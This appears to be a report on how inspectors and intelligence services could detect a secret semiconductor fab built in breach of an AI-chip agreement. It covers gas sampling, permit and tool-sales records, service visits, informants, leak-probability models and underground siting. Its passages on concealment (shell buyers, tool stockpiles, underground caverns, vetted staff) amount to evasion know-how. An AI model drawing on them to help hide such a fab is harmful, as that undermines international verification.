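The main difficulty for a foreign intelligence service is getting close enough. A ship outside another country's territorial waters is at least 22 km from the coast. Even if plant B stood on the shore, its plume would add only about 5 ppt at that distance without abatement and 0.25 ppt with it. A traveller with a small steel flask could collect air much closer to the plant, at least if it is beside a public road.

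A clear rise in CF4 and NF3 would be strong evidence against a claim that the site is a warehouse, battery plant or data centre, since none of these normally uses the gases for production. It would be little evidence against a claim that the site makes display panels. If the fab is plant C, inside a real display factory, the factory's own exhaust would contain the same gases, probably in larger amounts than the fab's.

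## Tracing builders, suppliers and tool deliveries

Satellites and air samplers can detect a fab only after work on the site begins. Records can start earlier, because a builder normally has to acquire land, apply for permits and sign contracts first.

### From a company name to a plot of land

An environmental form for a memory-chip plant in Beijing shows how much these records can contain. The Chinese design institute CEEDI prepared it for a project called "integrated circuit standard factory building (phase II)", on which construction was due to start in August 2022. The form names the owner, Changxin Jidian, and gives the site's coordinates, its three plots of land, a planning permit number, and the height and floor area of each building. The plant would have 46 dedicated 10-kilovolt power lines, 39 stacks for acid exhaust and a warehouse for silicon wafers. The warehouse would be hard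 to explain if the owner claimed the plant was a display factory.

The owner's name links the form to equipment sales. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists Changxin Jidian as a customer of the five largest makers of chipmaking tools. An analyst who knew only that the company was buying tools could search environmental filings for its name to find out where to point a satellite. But Changxin Jidian wasn't hiding the plant, so this is close to the best the method can do.

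Other Chinese fabs have left similar records. 润西微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021), the environmental impact form for a 300 mm fab in Chongqing, gives a street address, coordinates and a contact's phone number. In 2021 a district government in Shenzhen published a document giving the size of a new SMIC plant, as Che reported in the South China Morning Post. According to the document, the plant would mainly make display-driver and power-management chips on mature processes. Such a document can lead an analyst to a fab, but it doesn't prove that the fab will make only what the owner declared.

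| Record | Who holds it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land transfer | Local land office | Often, where governments publish land sales |
| Environmental filing | Local authority and the firm that wrote it | Yes, for many ordinary Chinese fabs |
| Application for power | Electricity company | Rarely, unless a filing repeats the details |
| Cleanroom contract | Contractor, sometimes also its stock exchange or home government | Partly, through listed contractors' annual reports |
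| Gas-supply contract | Gas company | Sometimes, if a listed supplier announces it |
| Tool shipment | Toolmaker, freight firm, customs and export-licensing offices | Mostly as totals for a country or region |
| Installation crew | Toolmaker or subcontractor | No, apart from what people notice near the site |
| Service visits | Toolmaker or independent repair firm | No |

A government hiding a fab can suppress land, environmental and power records, because its own officials and utilities hold them. It has much less control over foreign companies' records. Even if it uses only domestic contractors and gas suppliers, it may still have to buy tools abroad.

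Contractors are worth watching because relatively few firms can build a large cleanroom. The House Select Committee cites the 2022 annual report of Yaxiang, a cleanroom contractor listed in Shanghai, as one source on a Huawei-linked fab. In 2023 Bloomberg identified several Taiwanese contractors at a construction site in Shenzhen from the names and logos on workers' safety vests, according to an extract published by OODA Loop. Taiwan's economics ministry then began checking whether the firms had stayed within the investments it had approved, the South China Morning Post reported.

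### What equipment sales have revealed

The most detailed public evidence on tool sales comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their sales figures and 30 largest customers in China. These five companies make 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. They received $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

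Comparing the customer lists revealed more than the totals did. Eight Chinese companies appeared on all five lists, and five were under US restrictions. The committee had already linked three of those five to Huawei's network of fabs. A company that buys large amounts from all five toolmakers is probably equipping a whole production line, because each toolmaker specialises in different steps.

Changes in a supplier's sales can also expose a new buyer. Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies that would be under restrictions by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee inferred that new firms may have been taking over from the restricted ones, but it did not accuse Lam of breaking any law. An analyst looking for a secret fab could watch for a little-known company that starts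 buying as a known chipmaker stops.

The figures have several weaknesses. The toolmakers' financial years end at different times, and the committee assumed the data they supplied were accurate. It left Applied Materials out of some comparisons because the company had used an older list of restricted firms and had not counted their affiliates. Most of the underlying documents are not public. The inquiry covered only five toolmakers, none of them Chinese, and its published figures are totals for companies, not for individual sites.

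SemiAnalysis estimated in October 2024 that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate included a forecast for the rest of the year, and SemiAnalysis cited only company reports and its own analysis as sources. The total also depends on which firms belong to the network, and SemiAnalysis called its family tree of those firms incomplete. The House Select Committee's customer lists support the claim that some of these firms were major buyers, but they don't confirm the $7.3 billion.

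Plant B, with a little over $2 billion of tools, would be a much smaller customer. If it bought them over two years, it would account for about 2.6% of the five toolmakers' annual sales to China. A toolmaker's 30 largest customers can't average more than 3.3% of its sales there, and most of them must buy less than the average because a few buy so much. A single company buying for plant B would therefore probably be on the list of the 30 largest. Ten shell companies, each placing a tenth of the orders, might not be. If an established chipmaker added plant B's tools to its own orders, its position on the list wouldn't change much.

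Lithography machines are easier to track individually. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024. This kind of machine can print 7 nm-class chips, and Plant B would need only about two to four. ASML should know who bought each one, but an analyst also has to find out where it is now.

### Why a sale does not give an address

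The buyer named on an invoice may be a shell company set up to hide the real customer. Suppliers can miss this even when the law requires them to check. According to the 2026 report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (small chips that a packaging plant joins into a processor) for the design firm Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. A shell company could buy tools in the same way.

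Even a genuine buyer may have many sites. Between January 2021 and September 2024, one toolmaker applied for 66 US licences to export to SMIC or its affiliates, and most of its applications covered many affiliates at once. An official can't tell from such an application which of the group's buildings the tools will go into.

Buyers can also move tools after delivery. SemiAnalysis describes how a company can have tools sent to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. If an unrestricted fab is next to a restricted one, a tool might have to be moved only a few hundred metres. A fab that closes a production line can sell its tools second-hand, and the original maker may never learn who bought them.

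Stockpiles make this worse. If a government had stored all of plant B's tools before an agreement began, it would not need to buy more, and inspectors watching new sales would find nothing. They would have to start with past sales and ask each owner to show where its tools are.

Customs data are usually too coarse to locate a site, and even their totals can be misleading. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customs recorded $2 billion of direct shipments of US-origin tools in 2025, down more than 34%, which implies a little over $3 billion in 2024. But Lam alone received about $6.3 billion from China in its 2024 financial year, according to the House Select Committee's figures. Part of the gap is income from services, and part probably comes from tools that US companies make in Malaysia and Singapore.

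Provincial import data can at least narrow the search. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that equipment imports were increasingly concentrated in places with major fabs, such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. A jump in imports to a province with no known fab would be suspicious. In Guangdong, plant B's tools would be hard to distinguish from other buyers' imports, and the province covers about 180,000 km².

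### What service visits add

A sales record shows who bought a tool and when, but a service engineer has to go to the tool's current location. Fedasiuk and Torres report that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work on site in China. At that rate, three or four scanners would need six to eight visits a year, each by someone who knows the machine's serial number.

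An analyst can also identify the site's owner from the paperwork for these visits. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for US licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers and to its own repair subsidiaries in China, listing all of them as end users. The US government had approved none of these applications when the House Select Committee reviewed them. An analyst can still use such applications to learn which companies have machines that need parts.

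A lack of service visits may also be a clue. If ASML sold a scanner and nobody has asked for parts or maintenance for two years, the machine may be in storage, broken, or in use somewhere and maintained by another firm. China has several hundred DUV machines, few enough for an inspectorate to ask about each one that no longer appears in the service records.

This evidence gets weaker if a fab can maintain its tools without the manufacturer's help. According to a Financial Times report that the House Select Committee cites, Chinese fabs have upgraded older ASML machines using second-hand parts and independent engineers. Those upgrades helped them keep making 7 nm chips without buying new restricted tools. A secret fab could train its own repair staff, although it would probably lose more production to breakdowns.

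Remote diagnostics could provide similar evidence. A tool that sends performance data to its maker shows that it is running, and its network connection may indicate where. A secret fab would presumably keep its tools offline, and there seems to be no published case of anyone finding a fab this way. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that toolmakers fit location trackers to their tools, report suspected violations to the US Commerce Department, sell only to final users and inspect the fabs regularly. An owner could disable a tracker, but the loss of its signal would give the toolmaker a reason to ask for a visit.

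US officials who want to check a tool in China currently need advance approval from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them during the visit, according to the committee's 2026 report. By the time they arrive, the owner may have moved the tool or prepared an explanation.

The same report describes a 7 nm production line planned at an existing Huali Microelectronics fab in Shanghai. Reuters had reported the plan, but the tool suppliers remained unidentified. The committee warned that the fab might have all the tools it needed before governments agreed to restrict it. Outsiders will have even more trouble identifying the suppliers of a fab they don't know exists.

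### As Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones

All this depends on foreign companies having something to report, and Chinese fabs are buying more of their tools at home. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) that their share of spending on new tools was only about 23%. This suggests Chinese tools are cheaper on average.

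Newer plants may rely much more on Chinese equipment. The memory maker YMTC plans to get up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). Flash memory depends less on fine lithography than AI processors do, so 70% would be harder to reach in a secret AI-chip fab. But government policy also pushes fabs toward domestic equipment. According to GDN Online, a source told Reuters that fabs must use at least 50% domestic equipment, and that this requirement had sped up work on etching tools at the toolmaker Naura, which was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line.

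If plant B matched the 35% average for Chinese-made tools, about 195 of its 300 tools would be foreign. At 70%, about 90 would be. The foreign tools would almost certainly include the scanners. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University, gives Chinese companies 10.2% of the 2025 world market for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8% for deposition tools, but only 0.2% for lithography. Sales and service records for scanners should therefore remain useful longer than those for most other tools. Scanner records would also become much less useful if China could make its own immersion DUV machines in quantity. SMIC has been testing a Chinese prototype.

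The House Select Committee notes that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. Foreign companies that sell lenses, pumps or valves might therefore notice an increase in orders from a Chinese toolmaker. That would suggest the toolmaker was building more machines, but tracing them to a particular fab would require its own records, which the Chinese government could keep secret.

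Public tenders and filings could also disappear, though there is little evidence that this is happening. Outsiders could evidently still see at least some tenders in 2025. In December of that year, Fudzilla, citing Reuters, reported that procurement data showed 421 orders that year by state-affiliated buyers for Chinese lithography machines and parts. The orders totaled about 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan each, so most were probably for parts.

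The clearest example of a censored filing is for a sensor research centre in Nanjing, not a fab. The copy published by the city's Jiangbei New Area administration (南京江北新区管理委员会) has asterisks in place of the project code, contact and investment, but still gives the site's coordinates.

A builder serious about secrecy would publish no filing, but a missing filing can also be a clue. If 450 of the 500 wrong sites in the earlier satellite search had filings that matched their buildings, the analyst could set those aside for now and start with the other 50 and any secret fab without a filing. This check would miss a fab with a convincing false filing. It would also miss one in a country that withheld every factory's filings, because a missing filing would no longer distinguish the fab from its neighbours.

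## Workers and informants

A builder can keep a plant out of every public record but still needs people to construct and run it. Any of them might talk to a friend, a reporter or a foreign intelligence service.

### How many people would know

TSMC's site in Arizona offers some of the best public staffing figures. Its first fab employed 3,000 people in 2025, and the company expected to need 6,000 for three fabs, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). Under an earlier plan, 4,500 employees would make 600,000 wafers a year at two fabs, according to EP&T's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona* (2022). That is 90 employees per 1,000 monthly wafer starts.

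At that ratio, plant A would have about 1,800 staff and plant B about 240. The second figure is too low, because much of a fab's work is looking after tools, and plant B has 15% as many tools as plant A for 13% of the output. Plant B also runs day and night, so covering one job all week takes four or five people. A better guess is 400. The Government of Japan (2024) similarly expected the plant of Rapidus, the small Japanese fab, to involve several hundred engineers.

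Construction takes more people than production. More than 10,000 workers helped build the Arizona site, which suggests about 5,000 for plant A. Plant B has 15% of plant A's floor area but needs all the same trades, so it might take 1,000. The installer figures in the table are based on four people spending six weeks on each tool, with the work lasting a year. The last two rows are guesses.

| Group | Plant A | Plant B | What most of them would know |
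|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 5,000 | 1,000 | Their own task, and perhaps that the building has a cleanroom |
| Tool installers | 1,000 | 150 | That it is a fab, and what their own tool can do |
| Plant staff | 1,800 | 400 | That it is a fab; the process engineers also know the node |
| Suppliers and drivers | 500 | 150 | What they deliver |
| Officials and security managers | 200 | 100 | The purpose of the plant |
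| Total | 8,500 | 1,800 | |

Roughly 3,000 people would know that plant A is a fab, and 650 would know it of plant B. Workers who don't know could still help an analyst find the site. At the Rapidus plant, the construction firm Kajima hired local companies to clear snow from the roads before workers arrived at 6 a.m., according to Fortune (2024). A snowplough driver at a secret site couldn't say what people do there, but could report that hundreds of them go through an unmarked gate every morning.

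A technician may also know that a plant is a fab without realizing that it breaks an agreement, because they may assume that the government has declared it. If the agreement's members published the list of declared fabs, all 650 people could check whether the plant was on it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest letting AI companies' employees confidentially view some of their employer's declarations and point out anything false.

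Plant C would need far fewer builders, since its shell already exists. But the host factory's employees would see strangers going into a wing they themselves can't enter.

### Why experienced engineers are easier to trace

A builder can replace most of these people, but would have much more trouble replacing engineers who have already brought an advanced process to a good yield. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. That estimate is plausible for people who could lead the work, but too low for everyone with useful experience, since TSMC alone has more than 80,000 employees.

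Even open projects struggle to find such people. TrendForce reports that local talent is limited in Arizona and that TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers there on three-year postings. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus sent over 150 engineers to learn IBM's process at its research site in Albany, New York.

Engineers at this level usually have a public history. They list their jobs on career sites, publish papers, appear as inventors on patents and travel to conferences. The managers of a secret project can tell them to stop, but an analyst may notice that they have. But engineers also drop out of public view when they retire or change careers. Suppose an analyst follows 3,000 engineers and 5% of them drop out this way each year. If a secret fab recruits another 30, the analyst has 180 names, and only one in six works at the fab. A group would stand out more than an individual,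 for instance if eight people who once worked on the same process all went quiet within a few months and their families moved to the same city.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a more aggressive approach to detecting secret AI projects. Intelligence agencies would identify people likely to do restricted work, then search financial records for signs of hiring and make false job offers to catch those willing to take part. The false offers might also deter honest engineers from accepting real ones, since they couldn't tell the two apart.

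A state that already has an advanced fab can avoid much of this exposure by moving engineers from a declared plant to the secret one without changing the employer on their public profiles. Inspectors would then need to get the declared plant's staff list and ask where the missing people had gone.

### The Shenzhen laboratory

A project exposed in December 2025 shows that a state can hide such people well, but that the secret can still get out. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Its team of former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the Dutch company's EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to a customer in China. The prototype filled nearly a factory floor. By early 2025 it was generating EUV light, but it had not made any working chips. The government wanted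 chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

China began a recruitment drive for chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were prime targets because they had the knowledge and few remaining professional ties. Their silence would also surprise an analyst less than anyone else's, and European privacy law limits how far ASML can track them.

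One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk. Intermediary companies sometimes bought parts to hide the real customer from sellers.

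Huawei coordinated a wider network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. Its chip teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week. Managers restricted phones for the more sensitive work and kept the teams apart, so that one team did not know what another was doing.

The laboratory and its machine were secret, and they became known because people talked. Two people with knowledge of the project described the prototype, and several others told Reuters anonymously about Huawei's role and the recruiting. Parts of the research were already public, and Reuters used public evidence too. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, had joined a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Chinese media had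 also described two teams working on EUV light sources, according to Asia Times.

Later reporting does not suggest that the machine is any closer to production. In August, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still described it as a prototype that had made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, openly presented its own EUV light source, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that it performs far below commercial requirements. One expert Jo interviewed thought such announcements might be partly meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. A government with that motive might also want a secret project to leak. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that this happened in Shenzhen, but an analyst should consider the possibility with any informant.

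Someone building a secret fab could find the case encouraging, because the report appeared about six years after the recruitment drive began and most of a year after the prototype started working. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. If plant B stayed secret for ten months after reaching full production, it could make chips equivalent to about 260,000 H100s in that time, assuming a 50% yield.

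Several people still spoke to foreign reporters despite the aliases, cameras and isolated teams. The false names can't have hidden much from engineers who had already worked together, and any project that recruits from such a small field is likely to have the same problem. Foreign intelligence services may also have known about the laboratory long before Reuters did. But Reuters didn't give the laboratory's address, which inspectors would have needed. A working fab would be harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs regular deliveries and a much larger permanent staff.

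### Putting a number on leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model for the chance that a secret comes out from within. For a group of constant size, it is approximately

L = 1 − e^(−Npt)

Grimes estimates that each person involved has about a 4 in a million chance of exposing the secret in a given year. For 5,000 people over five years, the chance of at least one leak that exposes it is about 10% (5,000 × 5 × 0.000004 = 0.1).

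Grimes derived that value of p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI. Grimes assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of having been exposed by the time it came out, and solved for p. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives 4.09 in a million, and Tuskegee gives almost the same. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest figure so that the estimate would err towards secrets lasting longer.

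| People counted | Exposure within five years, p = 4 in a million | Exposure within five years, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 650 (know that plant B is a fab) | 1% | 55% |
| 1,800 (everyone involved in plant B) | 4% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 10% | more than 99% |
| 8,500 (everyone involved in plant A) | 16% | more than 99% |

(Grimes's exact formula gives somewhat lower results in the last column.)

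The lower value, 4 in a million, is probably too low for people who know the secret. The PRISM case counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000, and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 300 did, p would be 100 times higher. An estimate that uses the lower value should therefore count everyone at the plant, including the builders, and even then the value is meant as a lower bound.

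The value of p could also be lower in a secret fab. The estimate comes from three scandals that all became public, so it leaves out secrets that nobody exposed. Grimes accepts that this might bias the estimate upwards but expects his cautious choices elsewhere to outweigh it. The scandals also took place in a country with a free press. Nobody has a comparable set of cases from a strict security state, and three cases would be too few for a reliable average even if they were typical.

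The builders of a fab will leave after a year or two but will still remember what they saw. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced an incorrect formula for groups that change in size with one in which the chance of exposure can only rise with time. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

A more basic problem is that the model estimates the chance of public exposure, while a foreign government needs only one private source. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War shows how large the difference between the two can be. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Grimes's lower value would give about an 80% chance of exposure for that many people over three years, yet the project stayed out of public view until the United States used the bomb.

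The Manhattan Project's security was much worse by other measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. The leak rate was about 4 per 1,000 people per year, roughly 1,000 times Grimes's lower value. Most leaks were careless talk and did little harm, but Soviet agents also penetrated the project, as the Federation's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts. So even if the 10% figure were right for public exposure, a capable intelligence service could be much more likely to learn of the plant.

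### Rewards, interviews and defectors

An agreement could encourage people to come forward by paying them. Baker and colleagues point to the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. Exposing a secret fab might not lead to a fine, but the agreement's members could pay a fixed reward instead. A reward of $10 million would be 0.5% of the cost of plant B's tools.

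Rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would consider paying only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. Mulligan (2026) warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that a would-be informant can use AI to generate a false background, plausible reports and fake documents, which makes independent confirmation more important. A claim about a fab is easier to check than most because an informant who really works there can give its location.

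Insiders also need a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary encrypted messaging doesn't protect someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer is compromised. They propose that employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control. If everyone has to go and stay for the same length of time, the government can't tell who reported something.

Interviewing employees works for organisations that inspectors know about, but inspectors would have no list of a secret fab's employees. They would have to interview people whom the builder might have approached or hired, such as engineers at declared fabs, cleanroom contractors and toolmakers' service crews. Inspectors could ask an installer to name every site visited in the past year and compare the answers with the list of declared sites. The installer could lie, but to hide a visit, the rest of the crew would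 have to give the same false account of those weeks.

Lie detectors would probably not add much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes funding research on them, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Mulligan cites an AI model that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to be less accurate elsewhere. Even a 2% error rate on honest people would mean wrongly flagging 20 out of every 1,000.

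The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that some people would willingly report violations, because states would sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI. AI researchers seem more likely to report violations than fab workers. A process engineer may never learn what the chips are for, and the government would choose the fab's staff partly for their loyalty.

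A strict security state can also keep people quiet by watching them, housing them on site and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether rewards and protection would overcome a major effort of this kind. Foreign intelligence officers' work is also getting harder, because AI can search camera footage and location data for signs of a secret meeting. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, nevertheless expects human sources to become more valuable, partly because they can help check other evidence when fakes are common.

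A government could also put the plant inside an institution that already vets its staff. Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* reports that the US National Security Agency had a small fab at its headquarters, run by National Semiconductor since 1990. The agency itself eventually publicised the fab to attract more customers. But the fab's cleanroom was less than a third the size of plant B's, and the agency still relied on an outside company.

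Suppression works less well on people who can leave. Reuters reports that China gave passports to some recruits who were naturalised citizens of other countries and let them hold dual citizenship. These recruits may have homes and relatives abroad. A government can forbid them to travel, but that makes recruitment harder and may alert the people who expected to see them. Baker and colleagues include offers of asylum among the possible incentives, and these would be most useful to engineers like these recruits and to foreign contractors.

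Insiders have helped to expose secret nuclear work. A defector can also answer other governments' questions in person, which a source still inside the country can't do. The engineer in the invented case, for example, had to stay anonymous. But a defector may arrive years after the plant opened, and won't know what has changed since they left.

### Whether automation would leave fewer witnesses

Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would weaken any method that relies on insiders. Fabs already use machines to carry wafers between tools, but they still employ many people. TSMC expected its workforce to grow from 83,825 to more than 100,000 by the end of 2026 even as it turned to robotics and AI, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. TSMC is also building new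 fabs, so this growth doesn't show whether each fab needs fewer people.

If automation halved plant B's permanent staff, the number of people involved would fall only from 1,800 to 1,600, because the construction workers, installers and suppliers would remain. The number who knew it was a fab would fall by a larger proportion, from 650 to 450. The builder would gain most if AI could do the work of experienced process engineers, because the builder would no longer have to recruit the people analysts can trace most easily.

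Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training or leave it out, but the people who did so would also know about the violation.

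## What hiding a fab would take

A builder that knows how analysts search for fabs could put the plant underground, place it inside another factory, divide it among several buildings, or try to fool the software that sorts satellite images. Little public research covers these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "under-investigated" and think a state using it might hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect a secret fab to be larger and easier to find. Most of the evidence on hiding large plants comes from nuclear and other military sites.

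### Underground

Building a fab underground would hide nearly everything an analyst would look for in an image, including the tall hall, the ducts and the frame during construction. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) studied the problem for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*. They concluded that satellite images can help find an underground site and follow the activity around it, but don't readily show what the site is for.

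One of the largest examples is the 816 plant near Fuling, in southwestern China. It was part of the Third Front, Mao Zedong's programme of moving weapons work and industry into the interior, where they would be harder to attack. The plant was meant to produce plutonium. Construction began in 1967 and ended in 1984, before the plant ever ran, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010). The South China Morning Post reports that it has 18 artificial caves joined by 20 km of roads and tunnels, and that the tallest cave is 79.6 metres high. bne IntelliNews' *Project 816* describes how the government moved the local residents out, removed their town from maps and used a chemical machinery factory as the site's cover story.

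The International Panel on Fissile Materials says the 816 plant had never appeared publicly until April 2010, when it opened to tourists. This is weaker evidence that a fab could stay hidden than it seems, because the plant never operated and so never gave off process heat or waste. Foreign intelligence services may also have known about it without saying so.

Plant B, the small 7 nm-class fab, would need a much smaller hole. Its main building would cover about 9,000 m² and, at the 21-metre height of Intel's four-level design, would fill about 190,000 m³, not counting access tunnels. The 816 plant's builders removed 1.51 million m³ of rock to make about 104,000 m² of floor. At the same ratio, plant B's 36,000 m² of floor would require removing about 520,000 m³. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so plant B would produce between 285,000 and 780,000 m³ of waste, enough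 to cover 4 to 11 football pitches to a depth of 10 metres. Removing it would take 19,000 to 52,000 lorry loads of 15 m³ each. A new heap of that size is easy to see even in free satellite images, though a nearby mine or railway tunnel would provide an innocent explanation.

Plant A would need about 3.5 million m³, more than twice the volume of 816. A hidden commercial-scale fab inside a mountain is therefore implausible.

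For plant B, money is a smaller obstacle than time. Even at $500 per cubic metre, digging out 520,000 m³ would cost $260 million, about an eighth of the price of the tools. The soldiers at 816 removed about 190,000 m³ a year, and at that pace excavating plant B would take one to three years. Modern equipment could be faster, but the builder would still have to fit out the cleanroom afterwards, and every extra year gives satellites and informants more chances to reveal the project.

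The finished plant would also have to get rid of 13 megawatts (MW) of heat. The surrounding rock can't absorb much of it. The heat that flows into each square metre of rock after time t is

q = kΔT / √(παt)

Here k is the rock's thermal conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the cavern wall is than the rock, and α measures how fast heat spreads through the rock. With typical values for granite and a wall 10 °C warmer, q is about 2.6 watts per square metre after a year. Plant B's cavern would have about 26,000 m² of floor, wall and roof, which could absorb only about 0.07 MW, or half a percent of the total.

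The rest of the heat has to leave in air or water. If the air warmed by 10 °C, the plant would need to blow out about 1,100 m³ every second through very large shafts. Water can carry the same heat at 0.3 m³ a second, which fits in an ordinary pipe. An underground fab would therefore probably be near a river or have cooling towers outside, and either would narrow the search.

A fab that uses water for cooling still needs ventilation, because it can't recirculate air that contains acid or solvent fumes. If plant B exhausts 60 m³ of air an hour for each square metre of cleanroom, 100 m³ would leave every second. At 10 metres a second, that air would need openings totalling 10 m². The openings would be small in a satellite image, but the process gases would come out of them as they would from a stack, and someone downwind could still sample them.

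Dangerous materials would also complicate putting a fab underground. Silane, a source of silicon for deposition, can catch fire on contact with air. Arsine and phosphine, which fabs use to change how silicon conducts, are extremely poisonous. Liquid nitrogen expands to about 700 times its volume as it turns to gas and can suffocate people in a closed room. Surface fabs keep such materials in separate buildings, where a leak can disperse. An underground fab would need isolated chambers with their own exhaust and escape routes, or it would have to store the materials outside, where they could be seen. Its tunnels and entrances would also have to be wide enough for large tools that a rough journey could damage.

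A fab does gain one advantage from being built in rock, which moves very little. The springs that isolate the pumps and chillers from the lithography machines would also make the plant harder to hear. Happer and colleagues describe tests that detected a one-megawatt tunnel-boring machine from the ground 50 metres above it, but they expected the fans and machine tools of a finished site to produce much smaller signals. The best time to listen is therefore during the digging. In rock, a sensor has to be within about 200 to 600 metres to record the most useful frequencies reliably.

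Other sensors have similar limits. Radar satellites can measure the sinking that tunnels can cause in the ground above them. Above one British tunnel, 13 metres down in clay, the ground sank 2.2 cm in 23 days and 8 cm in 504 days. A cavern under 200 metres of hard rock would cause far less movement. A cavern also slightly weakens gravity above it. By Happer and colleagues' formula, an airborne instrument could detect a long cavern with a radius of 12 metres from up to about 350 metres away, through rock and air combined. But the aircraft would have to fly low over the site, which a government hiding a fab would not allow.

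The search for North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea shows how hard it is to find hidden underground construction, even with access to the ground. Hundreds of people searched with drilling rigs and seismic sensors and found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Defectors indicated that North Korea had already completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The North Koreans had masked the sound of blasting with artillery practice. Happer and colleagues credit the discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck.

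Technology has improved since then, but perhaps not enough. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures* says that detection still relies on "random tips and human intelligence". In September 2026, ASNT, a society for materials testing, reported that the laboratory had since detected a test tunnel by sending sound upwards from below. The method requires drilling boreholes at the site first, so it is of little use for searching a closed country. Scher and Thiergart add that sensing an underground structure may not reveal whether it is a data centre or something else.

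Analysts have learned more from what underground sites need on the surface. In February 2026 The New York Times' *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* used satellite images to describe nuclear sites in Sichuan that date from the Third Front. Construction there had sped up from 2019. At Pingtong, which has underground areas, the images showed a double fence, a refurbished main building and a 360-foot (110-metre) ventilation stack, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Serbian weekly Vreme also mentions new vents and equipment for dispersing heat. Feng (2026), in *Why has China doubled its nuclear capacity in the last decade?*, reports that a second site, Zitong, has a place for transferring loads between road and rail.

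Workers at a remote site also need housing. nuclear-news' *Revealed* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph, describes apartment blocks, an athletics field and a bus depot near a site that probably makes plutonium parts. In an empty valley, Plant B's roughly 400 permanent staff would need similar facilities on a small scale. Building in an inhabited valley could instead displace residents, who may ask why. According to OODA Loop's *As arms agreements fray, China secretly expands its nuclear weapons infrastructure*, three Sichuan villagers asked officials in 2022 why they were losing their land and homes and were told that it was a "state secret", a reply from which an analyst would know where to look.

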